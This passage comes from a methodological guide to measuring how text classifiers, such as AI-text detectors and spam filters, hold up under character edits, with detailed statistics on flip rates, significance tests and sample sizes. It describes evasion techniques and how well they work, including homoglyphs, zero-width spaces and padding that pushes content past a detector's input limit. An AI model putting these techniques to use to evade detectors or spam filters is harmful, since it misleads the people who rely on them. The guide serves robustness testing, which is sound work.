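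A tester should sort the edited texts by $\rho$ within each technique before comparing techniques, because pooling all the texts can give misleading results. In Li and colleagues' data, Binoculars detected 80.0% of the unedited texts, 74.3% of those with a $\rho$ of up to 0.05, 82.8% of those between 0.05 and 0.1, and 60.9% of those between 0.1 and 0.2. The rise in the second group is probably due to the mix of techniques rather than the extra editing. Paragraph breaks make up roughly half of that group, while most of the texts with changed case or deleted articles fall into the first.

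Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that held the amount of change equal. They replaced 20% of the tokens in machine-written texts with human writing, either in random places or at the end. Binoculars caught 92.0% of the original texts, 58.8% of those with random replacements and 65.3% of those with replacements at the end. Six of the seven detectors did worse with random replacements. The cause must be either the placement or the choice of passages, which also differed. The passages at the end were those to which the generating model assigned the lowest probability.

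### Edits that push the text out of view

Many classifiers read only a fixed number of tokens and ignore the rest. Li and colleagues used a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off the end of 5.2% of the unedited texts, 87.3% of the texts with homoglyphs and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces.

The edits cause this by adding tokens. A 300-word text has about 1,800 characters, counting spaces, and might take up 400 tokens. If a script puts a zero-width space after every character, and each character and each zero-width space needs at least one token, the text grows to 3,600 tokens or more. The first 512 tokens then cover at most 256 of the original characters, or about 43 words, and the classifier never receives the other 257.

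A drop in detection may then have little to do with the inserted characters, because a shorter text gives a detector less evidence. Li and colleagues prove, for an idealized model of text, that wherever reliable detection is possible, detection errors vanish as texts get longer. If a spam message has its suspicious link in the last sentence, 3,000 extra tokens of any kind will push the link past the filter's limit. The tester would report that zero-width spaces fool the filter, although a long, harmless introduction would have had the same effect.

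RAID's results for Binoculars probably have this problem. Li and colleagues found that with the 512-token limit, Binoculars caught 37.6% of the homoglyph texts, almost exactly the 37.7% in RAID, which suggests that RAID's test used a similar limit. It is unclear how much of the 42-point drop comes from the lost text.

A tester can separate the effect of lost text from the effect of the character edits by adding one run. In this run, the classifier gets the clean version of each text, cut at the word where the input limit cuts the edited version. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the full clean texts, 55% of the shortened clean texts and 40% of the edited ones. Then 25 points of the drop come from the missing text and 15 from the character edits. Alternatively, the tester can use only texts whose edited versions fit within the limit.

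Truncation also affects the measurement of strength, because Li and colleagues compute $\rho$ on the tokens that the detectors scored, which leaves out edits beyond the limit. Because $\rho$ counts added tokens, it rises faster than the share of words affected. If ten one-token words in a 100-token text each break into four tokens, 10% of the original tokens have changed, but $d$ is 40 and the edited text has 130 tokens, so $\rho$ is 0.31. A report should state whether it measures strength by $\rho$ or by the share of words affected.

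Lost text and broken tokens don't always make detection harder. A simple detector that flags text its language model finds predictable caught 61.3% of the unedited texts, 91.4% of those with homoglyphs and all of those with zero-width spaces. When every second character is the same invisible code, a language model soon assigns it a high probability, which probably makes the whole text look predictable. The 100% rate doesn't show that the detector is good at recognizing machine writing, since Shill and Nandi found that zero-width characters also get human texts flagged. Still, a tester who ranks techniques by the drop in detection would place zero-width spaces last against this detector.

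### The 2025 shared task

RAID's fixed rates also affect what later work on it can show. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) invited teams to build detectors for the benchmark. The teams knew all 11 techniques in advance and had the code that produced the edits. The two winners, Leidos and Pangram, each caught 97.7% of the machine-written texts overall, again with 5% of human texts wrongly flagged. The organizers found homoglyphs the hardest technique to defend against, with a detection rate of 49.2%.

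The 97.7% is for the best entries, while the 49.2% is an average over 26 detectors, made up of 22 entries from nine teams and four older detectors that served as baselines. The average gives weak entries the same weight as the best ones. One entry caught only 3.2% of unedited texts, and two others, whose team had not trained them on RAID, caught about 57% of unedited texts but less than 4% of texts with homoglyphs.

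For the winners, paraphrases were harder than homoglyphs:

| | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces | Paraphrases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos (best entry) | 97.3% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| Pangram | 91.9% | 99.3% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| Average of all 26 detectors | 49.2% | 67.9% | 60.6% | 64.3% |

Even the ranking by average changes if each team is counted once. When only the best overall entry from each of the nine teams is included, the mean is 63.5% for homoglyphs and 60.7% for paraphrases. So whether homoglyphs were "the hardest attack" depends on which detectors are averaged.

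Dugan and colleagues conclude that homoglyphs are difficult to withstand without cleaning the text first. Pangram normalized all its input, but the Leidos system did better on homoglyphs, and its description mentions no such step. Training on edited examples may be enough when the edits in the test follow the same rule. Every listed letter is replaced in all of RAID's homoglyph texts, and a detector that learns to handle that pattern may still fail on a text with only ten look-alikes. The 97.3% was measured at one extreme strength, and tests at several strengths would be needed to show whether it holds at others.

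### What to hold equal

To compare techniques fairly, a tester has to choose what to hold equal, and the right choice depends on what the comparison is for.

| Held equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Edited characters | Which kind of edit does more harm per letter? |
| Changed tokens | Does a technique do harm beyond breaking up tokens? |
| Legibility | How much harm can someone do before readers notice, or can no longer read the text? |
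| Cost to the attacker | Which technique is a spammer likely to use? |

The number of **edited characters** is the easiest quantity to match, and it doesn't depend on the model. In the 100-word text, 20 typos change 4% of the 500 letters. About 210 of the letters have a look-alike on RAID's list, and RAID counts the rate as a share of those, so a homoglyph script needs a rate of 9.5% to make 20 edits. The comparison is better if both scripts edit the same positions. For example, one replaces the first o in "doctor" with p, its neighbor on the keyboard, and the other replaces it with a Cyrillic о. Any difference in the results then comes from the replacement character and not from the choice of word. However, this limits the test to letters that have a look-alike.

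Two techniques that change the same number of characters can still break different numbers of tokens. This is a reason to report the token count as well, but not to adjust for it if the question is about the effect of changing letters. If look-alikes do more harm because they break more tokens, the extra harm is part of their effect.

**Changed tokens.** Matching techniques by the number of tokens they change removes the effect of that difference, which helps show why a technique works. If typos and homoglyphs matched this way lower accuracy equally, broken tokens probably explain most of the harm from both. If a gap remains, the tester can look for another cause, such as characters that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

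The count depends on the tokenizer. Li and colleagues' median of 0.984 for zero-width spaces applies to Falcon's tokenizer, but the figure would be zero for the original BERT's. Matching by tokens is therefore a poor way to compare models with different tokenizers, because each model would receive different edits.

RAID comes closest to matching techniques by legibility. If its rates are about as high as they can be without attracting attention, it is fair to conclude that an attacker who wants a normal-looking text can do more harm to Binoculars with homoglyphs than with misspellings. The large number of homoglyph edits would not make the comparison unfair, because the advantage of homoglyphs is that an attacker can make so many. But the researchers chose the rates by reading the texts themselves, and there is no evidence that readers would find a text with 20% of the listed words misspelled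 and one with 50% of its articles missing equally inconspicuous.

Readers' judgments give a firmer basis for matching strengths. Based on the judgments that Chen and colleagues collected, a matched comparison would use typos in 10% of the characters and look-alikes in 30%. The standard here is whether readers can still understand the text. This is looser than RAID's standard, because a reader may understand every word and still notice that something is wrong.

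**Resources the attacker needs.** None of RAID's techniques requires querying the detector before the single attempt, but their other requirements differ a lot. A few lines of code can replace every letter as easily as one, so there is little point in limiting a spammer with a script to 20 characters. RAID's paraphrases require a language model with 11 billion parameters. For a student who alters an essay by hand, each edit takes time, so a limit on the number of edits makes sense.

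The channel can also add to an attacker's costs. A single Cyrillic letter in a text message forces the phone to use an encoding that fits 70 characters into a message instead of 160, so a spammer who pays per message may have to pay two or three times as much, whereas typos add no cost. The technique that does the most harm per letter, per token and at equal legibility therefore may not be the one to defend against first.

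## Scoring the effect and telling a small one from none

A finished run gives the tester a label, and usually a score, for each text before and after the edit. Most reports condense these into one number per technique. The same run can look alarming or harmless depending on which number the tester picks. With a few hundred texts, a small effect can also be hard to tell from chance.

### Accuracy, flips and attack success

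Suppose a spam filter labels 200 messages before and after a script adds typos. It is right on 180 of the clean messages. The typos turn 14 of those into errors, but they also turn 10 of the 20 original errors into correct answers.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 166 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls by 2 points, from 90% to 88%. The flip rate, the share of texts whose label changes, is 24 out of 200, or 12%. The attack success rate counts only texts that the filter originally classified correctly, so it is 14 out of 180, or 7.8%.

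The drop in accuracy is the smallest of the three because flips in opposite directions cancel. With 14 flips each way, it would have been zero. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how common such cancelling is when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Across 1,707 comparisons between two models on the same test, the typical share of items that only one model got right was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different items right. With edited texts, flips may cancel more or less than this, and a tester can find out only by counting them in both directions.

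The flip rate also has weaknesses. It counts corrected errors as well as new ones, and if there are more than two labels, it includes changes from one wrong label to another. Some flips have nothing to do with the edit. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that, even at settings that should exclude randomness, rounding errors can make a language model answer the same question differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests it processes at the same time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a model's answers differed on 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two runs of the same unchanged model. The equivalent for an editing test is to run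 the clean texts twice. If the two clean runs differ on 4% of the texts, a 5% flip rate under typos is weak evidence of harm.

The attack success rate measures what matters to an attacker, since a spammer gains nothing from altering a message that already gets through. But it doesn't show how accurate the classifier was before the attack. A filter that is right on 95 of 100 messages and misclassifies 19 of those after the edits has an attack success rate of 20%, and so does one that is right on 60 and then misclassifies 12. Their accuracies after the attack are 76% and 48%. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If each random edit has an independent 2% chance of flipping a message, a spammer who tries 50 versions succeeds with 64% of messages (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A report that counts an attack as successful when any version gets through has to state how many versions were tried.

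When one label is rare, accuracy can stay high even if the classifier misses almost every example of it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are spam, and edits reduce the number the filter catches from 45 to 15. Accuracy falls by only 3 points, while the detection rate falls from 90% to 30%.

### Scores that move without a flip

Here are five made-up spam messages and the spam probabilities that a filter gives them:

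| Message | Clean | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.51 |

No labels flip at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 messages C, D and E reach the inbox. The average score has fallen by 0.28, so the tester can expect many flips from a slightly stronger edit or a higher threshold.

Score shifts can also cancel out, so it helps to report their average size as well as their direction, separately for each true label. Probabilities also bunch up near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. When the probability of spam falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the odds fall from 9,999:1 to 99:1. In log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, that is a fall of 4.6, the same as from 0.99 to 0.50. Log odds are therefore the better scale for models that are nearly always confident, such as the version of Laya that Brom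 attacked.

### Why edited legitimate texts need scoring too

Many tests of detectors, including RAID, fix the false-alarm rate, for example at 5% of harmless texts, and then measure how many edited spam messages or machine-written texts the detector misses. This makes detectors comparable even if their scores use different scales. But the harmless texts used to set the threshold are usually unedited, and a test that edits only the spam or machine-written texts can be badly misleading.

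| | Spam flagged | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Edited | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The second column shows that typos make this filter more likely to flag messages in general. Scoring only the edited spam would hide this and make typos appear to improve the filter, because misses fall from 20 to 10. Zero-width characters had a similar effect on the simple detector in Shill and Nandi's test.

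The choice of which texts to edit depends on who would make the changes. A spammer alters only spam, so edited spam and clean legitimate mail fairly represent an attack. Legitimate senders also make typos, so a test of accidental errors needs typos in both groups. If one legitimate message in ten has typos at the tested rate, the filter in the example flags 10.5% of all legitimate mail instead of 5%. An operator would probably raise the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, and the filter would then catch less spam. A thorough report gives the missed spam at the old threshold, to show the immediate effect of the typos, and at the adjusted one, to show how well the scores still separate spam from legitimate mail.

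The fixed false-alarm rate is an estimate. If a tester sets the threshold so that a detector flags 10 of 1,000 human-written texts, the nominal rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 texts, the threshold depends on one or two of them.

### Floors and ceilings

If a classifier does no better than guessing, its accuracy can hardly fall further. This floor effect is why typos barely affected the smallest PIXEL model. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, the July 2026 comparison of 41 models, includes an extreme case. One small reasoning model used up its limit of 20 output tokens before it gave an answer, so its accuracy on requests to a voice assistant was zero. No edit could have lowered that accuracy, so the model would have counted as perfectly robust if robustness were measured by the drop in accuracy.

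One remedy is to measure the loss in accuracy as a share of the classifier's advantage over guessing. With two equally common labels, a fall from 95% to 90% removes 11% of that advantage (5 of 45 points), while a fall from 60% to 55% removes half. Worst-case scores can also hit a floor. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting average-case results alongside them, because most attacks push worst-case scores so close to zero at high strengths that they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

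Ceiling effects come from texts that are too easy. On SNIPS, a set of requests with only seven possible intents, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged only about 20% over all the datasets. If a request contains several words that are each enough to identify the intent, a typo in one of them won't change the label. A tester who used such texts might see no effect from any technique and conclude that the classifier is robust.

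Score shifts can reveal an effect even when a ceiling keeps labels from flipping. Harder texts and texts whose scores are close to the threshold also help. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They show that such items use resources without providing information about whether a model got worse, and they cut a large multiple-choice test almost in half while keeping most of the items that flipped. However, the flip rate on the remaining texts is much higher than it would be on ordinary traffic, so a tester can use it to compare techniques but not to predict errors.

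### Several draws, but one text is one text

A script that places typos at random produces a different result each time. Editing every text several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from having picked these texts and not others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two for models that answer the same question repeatedly, and the same arithmetic applies to repeated edits. With $n$ texts and $k$ draws per text, the standard error of the average flip rate is

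$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{n}}$$

Here $B$ is the variance between texts in how easily they flip, and $W$ is the average variance between draws of the same text. Adding texts reduces the contributions of both $B$ and $W$, but increasing $k$, the number of draws per text, reduces only the $W/k$ term.

Suppose a fifth of all texts flip on half of their draws and the rest never flip. The average flip rate is 10%, $B$ is 0.04 and $W$ is 0.05.

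| Texts | Draws per text | Classifications of edited texts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.34 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.95 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

Doubling the number of texts helps as much as ten draws per text, with a fifth of the computation. Extra draws are worthwhile when labeled texts are scarce, or when the tester wants to know how often the prediction for each text flips. In comparisons between language models, Wang found that the noise from repeated answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated answers helped a lot. Whether this is true of typos depends on the classifier.

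Treating the 5,000 results in the second row as 5,000 independent texts would be a serious mistake, because it would give a standard error of 0.42 points, less than half the true value. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, warns about this error. To avoid it, a tester can compute the share of draws that flipped for each text and calculate the standard error from those shares. Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and records how much the result varies. It has to resample whole texts, along with all their edited versions. Kaplan, who asked each question in six wordings, resampled whole questions for the same reason.

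Different texts can also depend on each other. A hundred copies of one spam template with different names filled in provide closer to one text's worth of evidence than a hundred. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines a public ranking with 12,032 questions. After accounting for the similarity between questions on the same subject, the number of neighboring pairs in the top ten that the test could not reliably tell apart rose from four to six out of nine.

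The choice of texts adds uncertainty unless the test set contains every text of interest. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on all similar items. If a company only wants to know how a filter does on a fixed set of 200 important messages, only the draws are random. An estimate for next month's mail also needs to include the uncertainty from the choice of texts.

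### Forty-one models and one draw

The 41-model comparison, which edited each text only once per technique, used 500 requests to a voice assistant with 60 possible intents. Its analysis covers the 28 models that were right on more than 30% of the clean requests. Lowercasing the text changed nothing for any of them. Removing punctuation changed accuracy by 0.24 points on average and by no more than 1.9. Swapping adjacent words cost 2.2 points on average and at most 6.4. The losses from typos varied widely between models:

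| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported loss from typos | Probable loss in texts | Probable loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 42 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 67 | 13.4 |

The last two columns need explaining because the paper gives its losses in percentage points, but none of the four reported figures is a multiple of 0.2, the smallest possible change in accuracy with 500 texts. All four do match a whole number of texts if they are percentages of the model's clean accuracy. For example, losing 42 texts lowers accuracy by 8.4 points, which is 11.7% of a clean accuracy of 71.8%. If so, Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost more than ten times as many answers to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rather than nearly nine times as many.

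A net loss of four texts could mean five newly wrong and one newly right, or 24 newly wrong and 20 newly right. The 95% interval for the loss would be about −0.2 to 1.8 points in the first case and −1.8 to 3.4 in the second. The paper doesn't publish these counts, so readers can't tell which case is closer. It also uses only one random draw of typos. If the script edits each text independently, an interval calculated over texts already accounts for the randomness of the typos. But one draw can't show whether the four texts are fragile or just got unlucky typos, and a second draw might easily change the order of models whose losses are close. The paper describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's small loss as an observation from one draw, not a guarantee. The gap of 38 texts between the two Qwen models is too large for chance to explain, even if each model also had dozens of changes between right and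 wrong that canceled out.

Lowercasing had an effect of exactly zero on 28 different models, which suggests that most or all of the requests may already have been in lowercase, so the script had nothing to edit. Counting the unchanged texts would show whether this was the case.

Two choices in the setup also affect the numbers. The 500 requests were the first in the file, not a random sample. In a set of airline requests that the paper handled the same way, the most common label made up 74.6% of the first 500 but 70.8% of the whole. The models also wrote their answers freely, and any answer that didn't match a listed intent counted as wrong. Some of the harm from typos may therefore come from answers in the wrong form, but the paper doesn't report how many there were. Such scoring rules can have a large effect. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's answers to a set of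 math problems, the measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### When nothing flips

A test with no flips still leaves room for a real effect. If each text has a probability $p$ of flipping, the probability that none of $n$ independent texts flips is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Texts, none flipped | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
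|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Medical researchers face the same question when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize such trials, recommends the "rule of three" for samples above 30, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* emphasizes that the exact formula also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, for example, the upper limit for 300 texts is 1.5%.

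The $n$ in the formula is the number of texts. If five texts get 60 random edits each and none of the 300 edited versions flips, the bound is still 45%, because nearly half of all texts could be fragile and the sample could have missed them by chance.

The usual textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, is useless here. With $\hat p = 0$ it runs from 0 to 0, as if 20 texts had proved that nothing ever flips. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are also too narrow in small tests generally. With 100 items, their supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line of code. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is safe but usually wider than necessary. (In its ordinary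 two-sided form it puts the upper limit for 20 texts at 17%, because it allows only 2.5% on each side.)

### A drop of one point

Now suppose that a tester edits 500 texts, and 12 become wrong and 7 become right. The drop is 5 texts, or 1.0 point. Call the number of newly wrong texts $b$ and the number of newly right ones $c$. The standard error of the drop is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{19 - 0.05}}{500} \approx 0.87 \text{ points}$$

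The 95% interval is 1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.87, or about −0.7 to 2.7 points. The edits may have lowered the score by almost three points or raised it slightly.

This calculation is a paired comparison because it matches the two runs' results on each text. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of texts, with a clean accuracy of 90%, would have given an interval of −2.8 to 4.8, more than twice as wide. Pairing narrows the interval by removing the variation in difficulty between texts, which both runs share. Readers cannot calculate the narrower interval from a report that gives only the two accuracies.

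McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be due to chance, using only the 19 texts that were classified correctly one time and wrongly the other. If the edits have no net effect on accuracy, each of these texts is equally likely to have changed in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7. The usual approximation compares $(b-c)^2/(b+c) = 25/19 \approx 1.3$ with a chi-square distribution and gives a p-value of 0.25. An exact calculation gives 0.36. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and prefer either the approximation or a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.26 here. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which tests only for losses and gives 0.18. This is legitimate if the tester chose it before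 seeing the results.

By any of these versions, the drop is not significant at the usual 5% level. The data are compatible with no effect and also with a drop of 2.5 points. In a small test, even a large drop can fail to reach significance. If 5 of 20 predictions become wrong and none becomes right, accuracy falls by 25 points, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

The 41-model comparison also used McNemar's test, to compare its five best models on the clean requests. None of the ten comparisons was significant, and the paper sensibly concludes that this dataset alone can't rank them. It doesn't follow that the five are equally good. (The reported p-values, from 0.14 to 0.34, are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Two of the pairs differ by only one request in 500, and for such a pair the p-value should be close to 1 unless the models agreed on practically everything else.)

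### Showing that an effect is negligible

To call an effect negligible, the tester needs a margin, which is the largest drop that would not matter in practice. For a spam filter, a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting up to 20 more errors per 1,000 messages. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out an effect at least as large as the margin, whereas the usual test checks whether they rule out an effect of zero.

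The common version uses two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against a gain of the same size. With each test at the 5% level, a result passes both exactly when its 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. In the example with 12 and 7 texts, the 90% interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.87, or about −0.4 to 2.4 points. The upper end is above 2, so the result fails a 2-point margin. The test was too small for the tester to claim either that the drop is negligible or that there is a drop.

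A margin of 2.5 points would have turned the failure into a success, so researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, applied a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, and the paper labels the finding exploratory. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed. It calls these figures exclusion bounds because they show which effects the data rule out, but not whether the remaining effects matter. One estimated effect was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations, but the data excluded only effects beyond 0.43, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

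An effect can also be both statistically significant and too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' performance on a set of puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. Because the paper states its margin, readers who consider 5 points important can disagree with it.

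### How many texts to use

The number of texts needed depends mainly on how many of them change between right and wrong. Call that share $d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of $\delta$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The sample size needed to rule out a loss of $m$ or more when the edits have no net effect is $n = (1.645 + 0.84)^2\, d / m^2$. The table gives rounded results.

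| Share of texts that change between right and wrong | To detect a 2-point drop | To rule out a 2-point loss | To rule out a 1-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 780 | 620 | 2,470 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 1,550 | 6,180 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 3,090 | 12,370 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of texts needed. If the edits do cause a small drop, ruling out a larger one takes even more texts, because $m$ in the formula becomes the margin minus the true drop. In the example with 12 and 7 texts, if the true drop is 1.0 point, the tester needs about 2,340 texts for an 80% chance of showing that the drop is under 2 points. If the true drop is 2 points or more, that conclusion would be false, and adding texts won't make the tester more likely to reach it.

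Singh uses the second formula for equivalence in both directions. That gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that both pass is 60%. Raising that to 80% requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula, which increases the number of texts by 39%. A tester who cares only about losses can use the table unchanged.

A pilot run with 100 or 200 texts gives a rough value for $d$. Since more typos usually change more answers, the pilot should use the highest strength in the test. Many online calculators are designed for two separate groups, so using them here takes some care. Kotawala shows that with three of five common formulas and tools, a natural-looking adjustment for pairing gives about half the number of items needed, 515 instead of 1,028 in the worked example.

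These formulas become unreliable when only a handful of texts change, so simulation is safer. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The tester assumes shares of newly wrong and newly right texts, simulates thousands of test sets with those shares, applies the planned test to each, and counts how often the test detects the effect. Card and colleagues estimated that the SST-2 test set of 1,821 film-review sentences was large enough to reliably detect only improvements of about 1 point or more over the best model of the time, while the published improvements they collected averaged 0.57 points.

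Card and colleagues also warn that significant effects found in small tests tend to be larger than the true effects. With 100 texts, the exact two-sided McNemar test needs a net loss of at least six texts to reach significance. If the true drop is 2 points, any significant drop is therefore at least three times the true size.

### Testing many techniques

A tester who tries ten harmless techniques, each at the 5% significance level, has up to about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" drop (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the results are independent). Testing each technique at five strengths makes 50 tests, which would produce two or three false alarms on average.

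The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less sensitive. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. If typos, inserted spaces and homoglyphs have p-values of 0.003, 0.012 and 0.04, Holm's limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. The homoglyph result would fail under Bonferroni, which applies the 0.017 limit to every test. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and suits a broad search that will lead to further tests. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

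Any correction has to account for every comparison the tester ran. For this reason, *evalci* applies its corrections to all pairs of models, including those a user might have preferred to leave out. Correction also increases the number of texts needed to detect a given drop, by about 70% with ten techniques and Bonferroni's method.

Near-zero results need the same care. If ten techniques each produce no flips in 300 texts, the bound for any one of them is 1%, but a bound that holds for all ten at once with 95% confidence is about 1.8%. *PRISM* likewise used 98% intervals instead of 90% ones because it made five equivalence claims. The single claim that all ten techniques are negligible needs no correction, since every technique has to pass, but it needs a large test. If each harmless technique has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

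The technique with the largest measured drop probably came first partly by luck, so its drop will tend to shrink in a new test. Even after correction, a tester who wants to report it as the classifier's main weakness should measure it again on texts that weren't used to choose it.

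## What a near-zero result shows about a technique and about its family

One harmful edit proves that a classifier has a weakness, but a sample of harmless edits can't prove that it has none, because a permitted edit outside the sample might still do harm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defenses, calls robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

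The same asymmetry applies to families. Let $t$ be one technique in a family $F$. An opponent who may use any technique in the family can do at least as much harm as one who is restricted to $t$, so at a given strength

$$A_{\text{worst}}(F) \le A_{\text{worst}}(t) \le A_{\text{avg}}(t)$$

A test with random edits estimates only the figure on the right, and the other two can lie anywhere below it.

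A near-zero drop supports a claim only about one technique, as implemented in one script, at one strength, against one classifier, on one kind of text. Published results show that changing any of these can make a harmless edit harmful.

### No flips in a handful of messages

*Evasion Attacks* reports a near-zero result for a spam filter. The filter was an uncased DistilBERT model, a smaller version of BERT that ignores capitalization, trained on 4,459 text messages from a public collection. On 558 other messages it was right 98.75% of the time, catching 66 of 71 spam messages and wrongly flagging 2 of 487 legitimate ones.

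The paper then tested a few spam messages by changing them in three steps and recording the spam probability after each. The first step replaced some letters with digits ("network customer" became "netw0rk cust0mer"), the second added spaces, and the third appended a phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The edits were chosen in advance and did not depend on the filter's responses. The spam probability mostly stayed high, and no message went from spam to legitimate.

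The paper doesn't give the number of messages, but it discusses an "Example 5", so there were at least five. The filter had already missed Example 5 before any edit, so that message could not flip from spam to legitimate. If there were exactly five, only four could have flipped, and the 95% upper bound on the flip rate would be 53%.

Example 5 also shows that the digits reached the model. They raised the message's spam probability from near 0 to near 1, so the filter caught a message it had originally missed. The added spaces may not have reached the model, because BERT's tokenizer ignores repeated spaces between words. Only spaces inside words would have changed the input, and the paper doesn't specify which kind it used. The steps were also cumulative, so there is no separate result for the spaces or the closing phrase.

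These data support the claim that this DistilBERT filter still labeled a few messages as spam after one preset series of digit substitutions, added spaces and a closing phrase, but not the claim that DistilBERT spam filters withstand character edits. The paper makes roughly the first claim and explicitly warns against a broad version of the second.

### A weak attack and a strong one at low strength

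The paper also concludes that vulnerability depends strongly on whether a model classifies images or text, because its other experiment, on images, produced a collapse. But the two experiments differ in their attacks as well as their data. The image attacks used the model's internals to find harmful changes and were run at six strengths.

The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 10,000 test images. The weaker attack, FGSM, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then changes all pixels in one step. The stronger one, PGD, took 20 smaller steps and recalculated the directions after each. The first column gives the largest permitted change to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

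| Largest change | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap between the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.63% | 98.63% | no gap |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 points |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 points |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 points |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 points |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 points |

The attacks differ by nine images in 10,000 at 0.02 and by 2,773 at 0.15. At 0.02, each lowers accuracy by only about one point, so a tester who tried only that value could have concluded that the classifier was robust and that the choice of attack made no difference.

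The spam experiment used one mild series of edits and has no counterpart to the lower rows of this table, so its result doesn't show whether the filter would withstand much heavier editing or fail after two more substitutions. A fair comparison between images and text would require either searching for harmful edits to the spam messages or applying a few preset smudges to the digits.

### Nine techniques against real text-message filters

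Salman and colleagues ran a much larger test, with nine techniques and 17 filters. They trained seven of the filters themselves, took seven that others had published on Hugging Face, and used three phone apps. They edited only spam, so "accuracy" in their results means the share of spam caught.

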